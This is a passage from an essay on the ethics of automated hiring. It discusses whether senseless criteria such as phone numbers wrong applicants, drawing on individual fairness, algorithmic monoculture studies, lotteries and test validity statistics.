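Even if legitimacy comes before fairness, relevance may not. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, agree that legitimacy comes first, because it concerns whether someone should have a power at all, while fairness concerns how they use it. But they criticise Barocas and colleagues, among others, for confusing legitimacy with standards such as accuracy. A skilled investor might manage a spendthrift friend's savings much better than the friend does, but this doesn't entitle the investor to take over the friend's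 bank account. Similarly, a hiring model's accuracy doesn't entitle anyone to use it.

If Stone and Mittelstadt are right, accuracy and fairness are both standards for how people should use a power, and both come after legitimacy. Relevance would seem to belong with them, so it would not automatically come before fairness. Stone and Mittelstadt also assume that national law has already legitimised companies' power to hire and fire, so the question of legitimacy mainly concerns new holders of power, such as a software vendor that chooses criteria on an employer's behalf. And they don't think legitimacy always matters most. The apartheid government of South Africa, for example, was illegitimate but still justified in enforcing the law against murder.

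### Relevance as a part of fairness

The whole debate about order assumes that relevance and fairness are separate, and some definitions of fairness include relevance. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed that a fair rule treats similar individuals similarly. In their notation, the rule *M* has to satisfy

*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

for every pair of people *x* and *y*. On the right, *d* is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how different the two people are for the task at hand. On the left, *M*(*x*) gives person *x*'s chances of each outcome, and *D* measures how far apart two people's chances are. For a yes-or-no decision, *D* can simply be the difference between their chances of a yes. If two applicants are at a distance of 0.1 and one has a 60 per cent chance of the job, the other must have between 50 and 70 per cent.

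The phone rule fails this test. Two equally skilled applicants are at a distance of 0, but the rule is certain to hire the one whose number ends in 7 and reject the other. On this definition, a senseless rule can be unfair even when it treats the groups equally. Dwork and colleagues intended this kind of criticism. They give examples in which selection rates match but individuals are still treated blatantly unfairly, such as when a firm deliberately deals with the "wrong" members of a minority, possibly to prove a point.

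However, a rule can also pass the test without making any sense. If the employer gives all 1,000 applicants the same 10 per cent chance, every pair of applicants passes. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge this, and they rely on a separate calculation of the decision-maker's losses to make the rule useful. Castleman and colleagues require a valid résumé screener to treat people with identical qualifications equally and to give some weight to better qualifications, and individual fairness secures only the first of these conditions.

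The definition also needs somebody to supply the distances. Dwork and colleagues suggest a regulator or a civil rights organisation, and they call justifying access to the distances one of the most challenging aspects of their approach. Whoever says that two applicants are at a distance of 0.1 has already decided which of their features matter for the job. The logical claim therefore holds for individual fairness, since applying the definition requires first deciding what is relevant. But the thesis is about fairness between groups, and Dwork and colleagues prove that treating similar individuals similarly guarantees equal selection rates for two groups only if the groups have similar distributions of the relevant features. In the table, a perfect test produces parity when both groups are equally qualified and a wide gap when they aren't.

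Relevance also appears in theories of why discrimination is wrong. *Relative notions of fairness*, a later chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, sets out six. According to perhaps the most common one, an employer who rejects women does wrong because being a woman has no bearing on how well someone does the job. But irrelevance is only part of what makes discrimination wrong on this theory, because the resulting mistakes must also put a social group at a systematic disadvantage. If one employer rejects left-handed people, the decision is irrational, but it becomes a special concern only if left-handed people lose opportunities across society.

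The other five theories explain how even relevant criteria can be wrong. They concern needlessly coarse generalisations, prejudice, disrespect, characteristics that people can't change, and decisions that add to past injustice. If women are on average less likely to meet the strength requirement for firefighters, being a woman has some statistical relevance. But a fire service that excluded all women for this reason would still treat the strong ones badly, because it could test everyone's strength instead. Supporters of asking about relevance first can accept this, because they don't say that a relevant rule is always fair.

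Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021), in *Proceed with Caution*, raise a more difficult objection, that deciding what is relevant already requires a view about justice between groups. They argue that every formal measure of fairness depends on some idea of which people are relevantly similar. In one of their examples, a lender's accurate model assigns two borrowers the same credit risk because they are equally likely to default. One is a single mother who has gaps in her employment because she couldn't find affordable childcare, and the other faced no such obstacle. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach think treating them alike is unjust, because the social conditions behind her record make her case different.

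An employer who screens out applicants with employment gaps may reject a single mother because of hers. One approach is to ask first whether gaps predict how well someone will work, and only then whether it is right to hold this gap against her. If they don't, the employer should ignore them, and nobody has to settle what society owes single mothers. This works if the employer's aims, or the purpose of the job itself, determine what is relevant. It doesn't work if relevance depends on terms that everyone affected could accept, because then we can't say whether a gap is relevant until we know who is harmed by counting it and how they came to have one. So people who disagree about what determines relevance will also disagree about whether it can be settled before fairness.

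### What a gap between groups can reveal

The best-known case of a comparison between groups exposing a bad target is the American healthcare algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting their costs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. They estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those the algorithm selected for extra care from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

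Cost would have seemed a sensible target to many people, since sick patients generally cost more. An auditor who approved it on those grounds and left race for later might have missed the fault in the first check. This is evidence against always settling whether a rule makes sense before asking whether it is fair.

But the result depended on more than a comparison of groups. Patients with the same score had about the same actual costs in both groups, so an auditor who checked the scores only against costs would have found little wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because they also had data on illness, such as the number of chronic conditions each patient had. This let them check whether the target matched the goal for each group. Breaking the results down by race revealed a mismatch, which the illness data explained. If the goal was to help the sickest patients, the remedy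 was a target closer to health.

Data on groups can also explain why a criterion that looks irrelevant has predictive power. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach imagine a lender whose model finds that a neighbourhood's average temperature predicts credit risk. Temperature is linked to past injustice because American lenders and officials once denied loans to Black districts, a practice known as redlining, and those districts still have more heat-absorbing pavement and fewer trees. An auditor without data on race might dismiss the correlation as odd but harmless.

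Comparing groups is still an unreliable way to find senseless rules. The phone rule creates no gap in selection rates, so a parity audit would not flag it, while a sensible work test creates a large gap when the groups differ in qualifications. Narayanan reports that he and his textbook co-authors regard parity measures as diagnostics at best, which may warn of a problem in a system but should not be treated as constraints to satisfy. If parity is only a warning sign, it makes sense to calculate it early, since doing so takes little work, but to draw no conclusion from it until there is also evidence about the rule's relevance.

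### Which fault is worse?

None of these arguments shows that a senseless rule is worse than one that harms a group. A strong argument for the opposite view is that harms to groups accumulate. Someone who loses a job because of their phone number can apply elsewhere, since other employers presumably ignore phone numbers unless they bought the same software. But race may also count against someone at the next employer, at the bank and when looking for a flat. *Relative notions of fairness* adds that the resulting losses pass from parents to children, who start life with less and may then face discrimination themselves.

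Senseless rules may not affect people at random, however. According to Narayanan, employers use automated games and video interviews mostly for jobs in places such as shops and call centres, and rarely to hire the psychologists and engineers who build these products. If the products don't work, people on low incomes bear most of the harm. The usual parity measures would miss this because they compare applicants within one hiring system, and the engineers are not among those applicants. A senseless rule can therefore add to the disadvantage of a group that auditors don't track.

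How bad each fault is also depends on its size. In the first case in the table, hardly anyone would give up 35 qualified hires to raise the impact ratio from 0.88 to 1. But suppose the employer's only alternative to the phone rule were a test that hired 95 people from A and 5 from B, and 52 of the 100 were qualified. That test is slightly relevant, since it finds two more qualified people than the phone rule, but its impact ratio is 0.08. If relevance always outweighed fairness between groups, the employer would have to use the test, even though most people would prefer the phone rule.

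## Does a senseless rule wrong the people it turns away?

An employer that hires by phone number ends up with fewer good workers than it could have. That gives the employer a reason to drop the rule, but it may not give the rejected applicants a grievance. Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that one employer's senseless rule does not wrong the people it rejects, at least not by being senseless. They think the moral problem begins when many employers use the same rule, or similar ones, and the same people are rejected every time.

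### Does an employer owe applicants a rule that works?

Suppose Dana, a qualified bookkeeper, is one of the 1,000 applicants for the 100 jobs, and the employer rejects her because her phone number ends in 4. She calls the decision arbitrary, meaning it had no good reason behind it. Creel and Hellman ask what would make this a moral complaint.

A good reason has to be good for somebody. If Dana means that the rule should have served the public or her, she needs to show that the employer had a duty to do that. The wrong would then be breaking that duty, and calling the rule arbitrary would add nothing. Creel and Hellman therefore take the complaint to be about the employer's own aims, though this is only one possible answer to whose aims count. On this reading, Dana objects that the employer wanted good bookkeepers and used a rule that doesn't find them.

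Dana has to show that the rule does badly across all applicants and that the employer could have chosen a better one. It isn't enough that the rule was wrong about her, because even the work test in the earlier example gave 15 of the 100 jobs to unqualified people while rejecting qualified ones, and an employer may have nothing better to use. She can easily show both things about a rule based on phone numbers, but someone who had a bad day and failed a decent test can't show them about that test.

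The complaint also depends on what the employer could have known. Suppose it bought a test that several careful studies supported, but the test turned out to be useless in its own offices. The employer did wrong if it had a duty to use rules that in fact work, but not if its duty was only to use rules that the evidence supports. Creel and Hellman prefer the second standard, because the first would require employers to act against their evidence.

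Dana's complaint is that the employer pursued its own aims by a method that the evidence showed to be poor. Creel and Hellman find this an odd complaint, because she is in effect telling the employer that it has a duty to her "to do what seems reasonably likely to be good for you". They agree that the employer should weigh her interests against its own, but that doesn't oblige it to serve its own interests well. A shop that closes at lunchtime, when most of its customers are free, loses money and annoys people, but it doesn't wrong them.

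### Promises, protected traits and like cases

Creel and Hellman allow several exceptions. For example, an employer that promises to judge applicants on a certificate, and then ignores it, may wrong someone who spent a year earning one. The wrong in that case is breaking the promise, and they doubt that applicants have much of a claim if they merely relied on an advertisement. In their example, an employer interviews three candidates who all fit the advertised description, realises from the interviews that she had misunderstood the job, and hires someone with different qualities. They don't think she has wronged the three.

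An employer that rejects someone because of their race wrongs them, but in Creel and Hellman's view, not because the decision is irrational. Race and sex sometimes correlate with traits that employers want, so using them can serve an employer's aims, and the law forbids it anyway. They take this as some support for the view that whether a criterion works and whether it is permissible are separate questions. They add that asking employers for reasons may still help expose discrimination, since an employer that can't explain its rule may be hiding its purpose.

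Dana might object instead that the employer hired someone no better than she is, and that it should treat like cases alike. If this means applying the same rule to everyone, the phone rule does so. If it means treating people alike when they are equally suited to the job, Creel and Hellman think the objection repeats the earlier complaint that the rule serves the employer badly. They imagine a tall man and a short woman who are equally good at making widgets, and a program that picks her and passes over him. The program serves the factory less well than it might because it misses a good widget maker. But they have already denied that the factory owes applicants a program that serves it well.

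This reply leaves out the case in which two equally good people want one job. The employer has to treat them differently, so the most either can ask for is an equal chance. That request concerns how they are treated relative to each other and has nothing to do with the factory's output.

In *Against Equality of Opportunity* (2002), Matt Cavanagh had already questioned whether hiring the best candidate is a matter of fairness. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Against Equal Opportunity*, his main objections to meritocracy are that it has more to do with efficiency than with fairness and that employers should have some discretion over whom they hire. If he is right, a better bookkeeper who loses to a worse one can say that the employer chose badly, but not that it treated her unfairly. Cavanagh does not defend racist or sexist hiring, but his concern there is with employers who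 treat people with unwarranted contempt. An employer that uses a rule to reject people whose phone numbers end in 4 shows them no contempt. Cavanagh also does not rely on Nozick's view of property. According to a review in the London Review of Books, he takes Nozick's challenge seriously without claiming that employers may do whatever they like with what they own.

### High stakes and unearned advantages

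*When is automated decision making legitimate?* argues, on the contrary, that when a decision matters enough to people, whoever makes it has to justify the rule out of respect for the interests of those affected. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan apply this to private firms too, and they don't think it matters much that a rejected applicant can try another employer.

Dana's complaint is now that the employer set back her interests and can't justify doing so, rather than that it owes it to her to run its business well. A driver who soaks a pedestrian while rushing to hospital has an excuse that a driver who steers through the same puddle for no reason lacks, though neither owed the pedestrian a quick journey. Creel and Hellman accept something like this for criminal justice, where they say the interests at stake create duties of accuracy. The disagreement is then about whether a job is enough like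 a trial. One difference is that a rejected applicant can try another employer, while a defendant can't take the case to another court.

But the comparison with the puddle fails in one way, because the driver's detour benefits nobody, whereas the employer fills 100 jobs whichever rule it uses. When half of the 1,000 applicants are qualified, the phone rule gives everyone a 10 per cent chance. The work test gives each qualified applicant a 17 per cent chance and each unqualified one 3 per cent. The unqualified people whom the phone rule rejected therefore can't complain that a sensible rule would have treated them better. Dana's complaint is that someone worse got the job. To call this unfair, she has to assume that people who can do a job have a stronger claim to it, which Cavanagh disputes.

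T. M. Scanlon argues for that principle in *Why Does Inequality Matter?* (2018). He asks how an institution can justify giving some people better positions than others. Often part of the answer is that the positions do some good when people with certain abilities hold them. A hospital can justify paying surgeons well because patients benefit when skilled people operate, but then it has to select surgeons by a procedure that assesses skill. If it selected them by phone number, some people would get the high salaries without the benefit to patients that was supposed to justify the difference. A rejected surgeon could then say that the hospital has given someone else an advantage it can't justify to her.

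Scanlon's argument explains better than the appeal to high stakes why an employer's inefficiency might be other people's business. How widely it applies depends on what justifies the position. If a café pays the going rate for work that almost anyone can do, rare ability has little to do with the wage, so the café doesn't need to search for it. Someone could also defend private hiring as a whole by arguing that people should be free to choose whom they work with and that most firms choose tolerably well. That defence would still hold if one firm used a foolish rule. The argument is therefore strongest for hospitals, universities and highly paid posts, and weakest for a small private employer.

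### Pointless tests and unchecked power

Narayanan makes a different objection that applies even if a tool treats all groups the same. He argues that automated screening demeans candidates by making them perform for a machine and guess which tricks will work. One screening test records how long a candidate waits before popping a virtual balloon.

This objection applies only to tests that people have to take, so it doesn't cover the phone rule, which requires nothing of anyone. The objection isn't entirely about whether the tests work, since a balloon game that predicted performance well might feel just as silly. A pointless test also involves deception. Candidates give up an evening to the game because they assume that the result reveals something about them. An employer that doesn't care whether it does, as Narayanan suspects is often the case, is taking advantage of that assumption. Creel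 and Hellman could accept this by treating an invitation to take a test as an implied promise that the test is worth taking. The applicant would then have a real grievance, but it would fall under one of their exceptions.

Republican philosophers, who are unconnected to the American party, object to the employer's power. They hold that people are unfree when someone else can interfere in their lives at will. Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that this is true even if the powerful person is kind, because the other person still depends on that kindness. Elizabeth Anderson argued in *Private Government* (2017) that many American employers have this sort of power over their workers, including what they do outside working hours. On this view, a hiring rule based on phone numbers is a sign that nobody can make the employer explain itself.

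However, an employer that can impose any rule it likes has just as much power when it chooses a good one. The remedy would therefore be a check on the employer, such as a union or an appeal, rather than a better criterion. A single employer has little power over an applicant who can apply elsewhere. It has more over its own employees, and employers that all use the same screening software together have more over everyone.

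### What if the employer draws lots?

Suppose the employer drops the phone rule and announces that it will publicly draw 100 of the 1,000 names. It can still expect to hire only 50 qualified people. Creel and Hellman point out that an employer might hold a lottery because it thinks that is the fairest way to share out jobs. That is a reason for the lottery, even if the lottery doesn't serve the employer's interests.

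Carey (2024), in *Justice in Hiring*, argues that fairness often requires a lottery among people who are qualified enough. Work gives people the chance to develop skills, form social ties and gain recognition, which most people can't easily get elsewhere. Carey thinks everyone who can do the job adequately has an equal moral claim to it, even if some would do it better. But he also thinks employers need good reasons for turning people down and may not choose between them on irrelevant grounds. So he agrees with Cavanagh that the best candidate has no right to the job, but he can still object to the phone rule.

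A lottery among the 500 qualified applicants would answer most of the other objections too. The employer could justify it to the losers by saying that they were all qualified but there weren't enough jobs. It would also satisfy Scanlon's condition if the position is justified by having a competent person in it, though perhaps not if the justification requires an exceptional one. Nobody would have to perform for a machine, and an employer that commits itself to a public draw can't use it to reward friends or punish critics. A lottery among all 1,000 applicants would be harder to defend, because it would give about half of the jobs to people who can't keep books.

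In a single round of hiring, a lottery and a rule based on a fixed irrelevant trait can give applicants the same chance. Suppose an employer selects people by one digit of their phone number. If the digits are evenly spread and nobody knows the rule in advance, each applicant has a one in ten chance, just as they could in a lottery. The phone rule is easier to abuse, since a manager can choose the digit after looking up a relative's number. A fixed trait can also correlate with one that matters to people. Area codes, for example, correlate with neighbourhood and therefore often with race.

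A lottery and a fixed senseless rule differ most when people apply more than once. Suppose 20 employers each make offers to one in ten of the same applicants. If they hold separate lotteries, each applicant's chance of getting no offer is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. If they all choose people whose numbers end in 7, 90 per cent of applicants get no offers and the other 10 per cent get 20 each. Someone who loses one lottery may win the next, but Dana, whose number ends in 4, would be rejected every time.

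### When many employers use the same screener

*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, describe a common worry that applicants may be locked out of a whole market because one program rejects them for some characteristic.

Creel and Hellman think a senseless rule becomes a moral problem when many employers use it. They imagine a vendor whose records include a few graduates of Williams College, all of them terrible employees. The vendor's model may then reject every Williams graduate for every client. In their view, a single employer that rejected Williams graduates this way would wrong nobody. But a graduate who is rejected everywhere loses access to a large part of working life, and they argue that many moral theories would require a justification for that. A senseless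 rule has no justification, and even a sensible rule's justification may not be enough when the exclusion is severe.

Average error rates don't show whether every company is rejecting the same people. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, give the example of three companies and ten great candidates. If each company wrongly rejects two of the ten, each has an error rate of 20 per cent. If all three reject the same two, those two people are left with no company that will accept them. If the three pairs don't overlap, every candidate is still accepted by at least two companies.

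*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models trained on the same data tend to fail the same people. It compared how often every model failed the same person with how often this would happen if the failures were independent. For example, if two models each fail 10 per cent of people independently, both will fail 1 per cent. Using German credit records and US census data, the researchers trained some groups of models on the same people and others on separate samples from the same population. Sharing training data generally increased the number of people whom every model failed, even though the error rates were nearly identical. The effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that only compares groups could miss it.

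They also expected models built on the same general-purpose model to fail the same people more often. The results were mixed. For predictions about photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch shared more failures than those built on the same model.

Toups and colleagues compared three commercial systems for each of three tasks (recognising facial emotions, spoken commands and the sentiment of a text) on eleven datasets. In every dataset, all three systems failed on the same item more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On one set of spoken digits, the systems' error rates were 22, 26 and 47 per cent. Independent systems would all have failed on about 2.7 per cent of the recordings, but these failed together on 12.9 per cent. When a company improved its system, on average only 10 per cent of the improvement was on items that both rivals got wrong, although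 those items made up 27 per cent of the errors it could have fixed. Part of the overlap may arise because some recordings are harder than others. Human judges can also fail together, and in a comparison of skin diagnoses the dermatologists' results were even more uniform than the models'.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on hiring. It uses four years of records, covering 3.4 million applicants and 156 employers, from pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees played from how random other people played. It kept each applicant's results for 330 days and reused them for applications to other clients. On average, the models did not recommend 42 per cent of applications, and managers were unlikely to consider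 those further.

Among people who applied for four positions, 10 per cent got no recommendation, as did 4 per cent of those who applied for ten. If every application had an independent 42 per cent chance of failing, the figures would be roughly 3 per cent and 0.02 per cent. Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful baseline that took account of each position's rejection rate, and the real figures were still significantly higher.

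They contrast this with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms. The share of applicants whom every firm rejected was about what independent decisions would produce. But the researchers had designed the fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing, which weakens the contrast. Real applicants differ in ability, so some would be rejected repeatedly even if every employer judged them separately.

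Bommasani and colleagues couldn't measure how good the applicants were or whether the games predicted good work, so they don't know how many of the people shut out were unsuitable. When they ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, each applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. But people applying to a realistic range of jobs would have needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

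Language models may produce the same pattern even when employers buy them from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues had 20 models from five companies rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and compared some of the ratings with their own. The models tended to err in the same direction, and the more accurate models made more similar errors. The researchers then simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. About 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview anywhere if the firms ranked people at random, compared with about 20 per cent if each firm used a randomly chosen language model. If all the firms used the same model, they would all invite the same quarter, and the other 75 per cent would get no interviews. Some of the applicants without interviews may have been poor candidates.

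Castleman and colleagues found that the overlap depends on what an employer asks the model to do. When they made strong models from 2025 choose between two résumés, two models that were both wrong agreed more than 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. When the models could also decline to choose, agreement fell below the chance level of one in three. Employers might therefore avoid some shared mistakes by letting the software decline to rank candidates it can't tell apart.

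### Does a shared screener leave more people without work?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the fear of lockout is mistaken. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether the firms use one program or 90. When the first firm hires its top-ranked candidate, that person leaves the pool and the next firm moves down the list. A person rejected by one firm can therefore still be hired by another, even if the firms share a ranking.

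Simulations that count only interviews are open to a good objection, because they leave out who ends up in which job. When Kim and colleagues gave each of 30 firms a single job to fill from 60 applicants, those who found work got jobs they liked more when all the firms used the same model. The applicants it favoured had many offers to choose from, and the firms they turned down then hired others. Applying widely also mattered less under a shared model, where submitting 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chances, compared with multiplying them by seven when firms chose at random.

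A shared program could leave the same ten people out of work every year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent program will respond to new qualifications and recent work, so the people at the bottom will change. They add that separate programs can also keep excluding the same person. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. Each firm hires its top candidate, so A and C get jobs and B does not. If both rankings reverse the following year, A and C are hired again and B is still out of work.

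But the first part of that reply assumes a decent program, and a senseless one may depend on a trait that never changes. Suppose 100 equally able people compete each year for 90 one-year jobs. If every firm ranks them by birthday, the same ten people are unemployed for ten years. If the firms draw lots, total unemployment is the same, but each person can expect one year of it. Most people would think the second outcome fairer, and it probably does less damage, since long unemployment uses up savings and harms health. Hedden and Raghavan's defence of shared programs is therefore weakest when the program makes no sense.

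It is also hard to say who commits the wrong. Each employer can point out that it only bought a product, and that the applicant would have been fine if the others had bought something else. We also can't count on employers to change this out of self-interest. In a model by Kleinberg and Raghavan, two firms can each do better by using a more accurate shared program, whatever the other does, yet together hire worse people than if both had kept their own less accurate programs. Creel and Hellman suggest that the state should forbid any one company's algorithms from dominating hiring across a whole sector.

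### Randomising some decisions

Creel and Hellman also propose adding chance to the software. They imagine 1,000 applicants, ten of them well qualified. One model finds all ten except Juan, and another finds all ten except Alice. Each model makes one mistake in 1,000, so an employer has no reason to prefer either. If every employer uses the first model, they all reject Juan. Creel and Hellman would keep both models and pick one at random for each decision, so that Juan and Alice each have an even chance of passing every time they apply. After five applications, each would have about a 3 per cent chance of having been rejected every time.

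The philosopher John Broome argues that people with equal claims to something should get equal chances of it, and that people with slightly weaker claims should still get some chance. Hedden and Raghavan accept the first point for the sake of argument but see no good case for the second, since job candidates differ in merit and perhaps the job should go to the best. They also discuss an unpublished argument by Creel, drawing on Scanlon's earlier work, that people excluded by a shared system could reasonably reject it if an alternative that imposed little burden would reduce exclusion and not merely shift it to others. Hedden and Raghavan reply that getting past a screener is worth little to someone who still doesn't get a job.

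Their point about merit is weaker in the case of Alice and Juan, because the employer has no evidence that one is better than the other. It is stronger if randomising means passing over clearly better candidates. The proposal also works only if the vendor draws again for each employer and the models make different mistakes. If the vendor reused a single draw, every employer would still reject the same people. And if all the models learned from the same records to reject Williams graduates, choosing among them at random won't help a Williams graduate.

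### Is a senseless dismissal worse?

Creel and Hellman write about people who apply for jobs and loans. Suppose instead that a firm has to cut ten of its 100 bookkeepers and dismisses those whose staff number ends in 7. The same argument seems to apply. The firm harms its own business by not keeping its best people, but it doesn't seem to owe the ten a more efficient choice.

One answer is that the exceptions for promises and reliance cover many more people in dismissal than in hiring. A long-serving employee may have arranged her life around the job, while an applicant has usually only spent an afternoon filling in a form. Even if the firm never promised the employee a job for life, it probably told her every year that good work would count. Creel and Hellman are unsure how much reliance can justify, but if it ever gives someone a claim to a sensible decision, it should give one to a long-serving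 employee.

An employer that rejects Dana by phone number doesn't find out whether she is good at the job, whereas this firm already knows how good its employee is and ignores it. That makes the decision harder to justify to the employee and makes Anderson's point about power more pressing. If good work doesn't protect people, they may try to protect themselves by pleasing whoever chooses the digit. A public draw among the 100 would remove that worry, and it might be fair if they were equally good and equally in need of the job. Otherwise it would ignore differences in need and length of service.

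It is less clear that already having a job makes losing it worse than not getting it. A bookkeeper with savings who finds new work within two weeks loses less than an applicant who has faced a year of unemployment and forty rejections. The applicant might have the stronger complaint if we considered only how much each person needs the job. The employee's complaint is stronger because of what she and the firm have done for each other, so it is weaker for someone who has just started.

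The two kinds of harm can also combine. Someone who loses a job because of their staff number and is still looking for work seven months later may be rejected by one employer after another whose software filters out applicants with long gaps in their work history.

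## Is it enough that a criterion predicts good work?

Phone numbers are easy to rule out as a hiring criterion because they don't predict good work. Software that searches an employer's records is more likely to find criteria that do, though nobody can explain why they do.

*When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives an example in which sneaker colour predicts running speed. The only supplier sells red pairs below size 8 and blue pairs from size 8 up, and runners with feet above size 7 are much faster. A coach who picks the runners in blue will get a faster team this year, and next year too if the supplier's stock stays the same. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan think we might still find the rule foolish or even objectionable. It is harder to say what is wrong with it, because a criterion could meet or fail at least four standards.

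- **Fit with past records:** the criterion goes along with good work among the people in the employer's data.
- **Prediction for new applicants:** it also goes along with good work among people the employer hasn't met yet.
- **A causal link:** it helps to produce good work, or it measures something that does.
- **An acceptable reason:** the employer can explain the link in terms that applicants understand and could accept as grounds for turning them down.

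Blue shoes meet both statistical standards in this town, but they have no effect on speed, and a runner with small feet would find the explanation unsatisfactory.

A criterion can also be causally linked to good results without being an acceptable reason to reject someone. Suppose a restaurant finds that waiters with a local accent earn bigger tips because its customers dislike foreigners. The accent brings in the tips, but that doesn't justify rejecting a waiter from abroad. Other criteria sound reasonable but don't predict good work. Many people would accept that a firm handshake shows determination, whether or not it predicts how well a bookkeeper will do the job.

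### Coincidence, change and gaming

Suppose the coach has notes on 20 runners and looks for anything the fast ones have in common. Half of the runners share a feature unrelated to speed, such as having a middle name or wearing a certain colour of sneaker. The chance that at least eight of those ten are among the ten fastest is only about 1.2 per cent. But if the coach checks 200 such features, and they are unrelated to one another, there is a 90 per cent chance that at least one will match speed this closely.

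Statisticians call this overfitting. It becomes less likely with more runners, fewer features and simpler models. The usual test, on records held back from training, detects most cases.

Such a test doesn't show that the model will work for future applicants. Developers commonly split one dataset into two parts, so the runners in the test bought their shoes at the same shop in the same year as the runners used to develop the rule. If a second shop opens and sells blue sneakers in every size, the coach's rule will stop working, even though it passed the test. Barocas and colleagues consider this kind of change, called distribution shift, a much more serious problem than ordinary overfitting. A coach who knew why colour predicted speed would at least know to watch for changes in what the shops sell.

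Runners may also react to the rule. A runner with size 6 feet could buy a blue pair in size 8 and stuff the toes with newspaper. This is gaming, which means changing a feature to get a different decision without changing the outcome the feature is supposed to predict. If enough runners do it, colour no longer predicts speed. Gaming doesn't have to be dishonest. Barocas and colleagues mention job seekers who spend money on credentials they have heard matter in their industry, and then find that the credentials helped them get the job but not do it.

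If the coach announces that 100-metre times will decide the team, runners will also react, but mostly by training, which makes them faster. A criterion close to the work can therefore stay useful after it is published, which is often not true of one that merely correlates with good work. If a criterion works only while it is secret, the employer has reason to question whether it measures anything close to the work.

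### How an employer can check a test

The most direct check is to compare scores with later performance. Ideally, the employer tests all applicants, hires without looking at the scores, and a year later calculates the validity coefficient *r*, the correlation between the scores and some measure of how well people worked. Few employers want to wait a year or hire people they expect to perform badly. Many instead test their current staff, who may try less hard than applicants.

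A good test can also look weak when an employer has already used it to hire people. The employer can study only the people it hired, and because they all scored well, their scores hardly differ, which shrinks the correlation between scores and performance. Suppose that scores and performance follow the usual bell curve and correlate at 0.4 among all applicants. If the employer hires the top 10 per cent of scorers, the correlation among those it hired will be only about 0.18.

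The employer can also check whether the test measures what its name suggests. A score for conscientiousness should agree with other measures of conscientiousness, such as ratings by people who know the applicant, and it shouldn't mostly reflect how fast someone reads. This check can't replace comparing scores with job performance, since a test may accurately measure a trait that makes no difference to the job.

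In a placebo test, the analyst applies the same method to an outcome that the predictor couldn't explain. If the coach's analysis also finds that sneaker colour predicts the runners' house numbers, the analysis is flawed. Researchers have tested formulas for rating teachers this way, by looking for "effects" of teachers on their pupils' height. Passing the test removes one reason to distrust a method, but it doesn't show that the method works.

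### What a correlation is worth

An employer who knows *r* can estimate how much a test improves its hiring:

expected gain = *r* × mean standardised score of those selected × spread of performance.

A standardised score gives a person's distance from the average applicant in standard deviations, the usual measure of spread. If performance rises in a straight line with scores, someone whose score is *z* standard deviations above average will perform, on average, *r* × *z* standard deviations better than the average applicant. Averaging this over everyone hired gives the formula. The last term converts the result into units such as sales per year.

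When scores follow a bell curve, the top 10 per cent have a mean standardised score of about 1.75. The table shows what the employer gains by hiring them instead of choosing at random, and how often the higher scorer of two randomly chosen applicants would be the better worker if performance also follows a bell curve.

| Validity coefficient *r* | Expected gain per hire, in standard deviations of performance | Chance that the higher scorer is the better worker |
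|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 53% |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 63% |

Suppose the standard deviation of yearly sales is £20,000 per person. A test with a coefficient of 0.1 then adds about £3,500 a year for each person hired, and one with a coefficient of 0.4 adds about £14,000. Even the smaller gain would be worthwhile for a large firm if the test is cheap. But if the firm has to hire half of its applicants, the mean standardised score of those hired falls to about 0.8, and the gains fall by more than half.

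The last column is closer to an applicant's view of the test. Someone who loses a job to a higher scorer on the weaker test has lost something close to a coin toss. So a criterion can be well worth using for the employer and still be a poor reason to give a rejected applicant. Barocas and colleagues ask how accurate a system has to be before anyone can justify using it, and they don't think there is an easy answer.

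The value of a criterion also depends on what the employer already knows. Suppose a runner's true speed has a correlation of 0.3 with shoe colour and 0.8 with time-trial results. Suppose also that colour and trial results are related only because both reflect speed. Combining the two gives a correlation of about 0.81, so once the coach has timed everyone, colour adds almost nothing. Likewise, an employer deciding whom to dismiss gains little from a statistical sign of good work unless its records of the work itself are bad.

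### The browser that predicted who would stay

Government Executive's *People Who Use Firefox or Chrome Are Better Employees* (2015) describes a real criterion that resembles the blue shoes. Cornerstone OnDemand, which sells recruitment and retention software, analysed about 50,000 people who had taken its online assessment and then got jobs in customer service or sales. Those who took it in a browser they had probably installed themselves, such as Firefox or Chrome, performed better and stayed in their jobs about 15 per cent longer than those who used Safari or Internet Explorer. The results were roughly the same on Macs and PCs.

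City A.M.'s *Are algorithms the future of hiring?* credits a very similar finding to a firm called Evolv, which had data on more than 30,000 employees. Both articles give the same figure of 15 per cent, so they may describe related work rather than independent findings.

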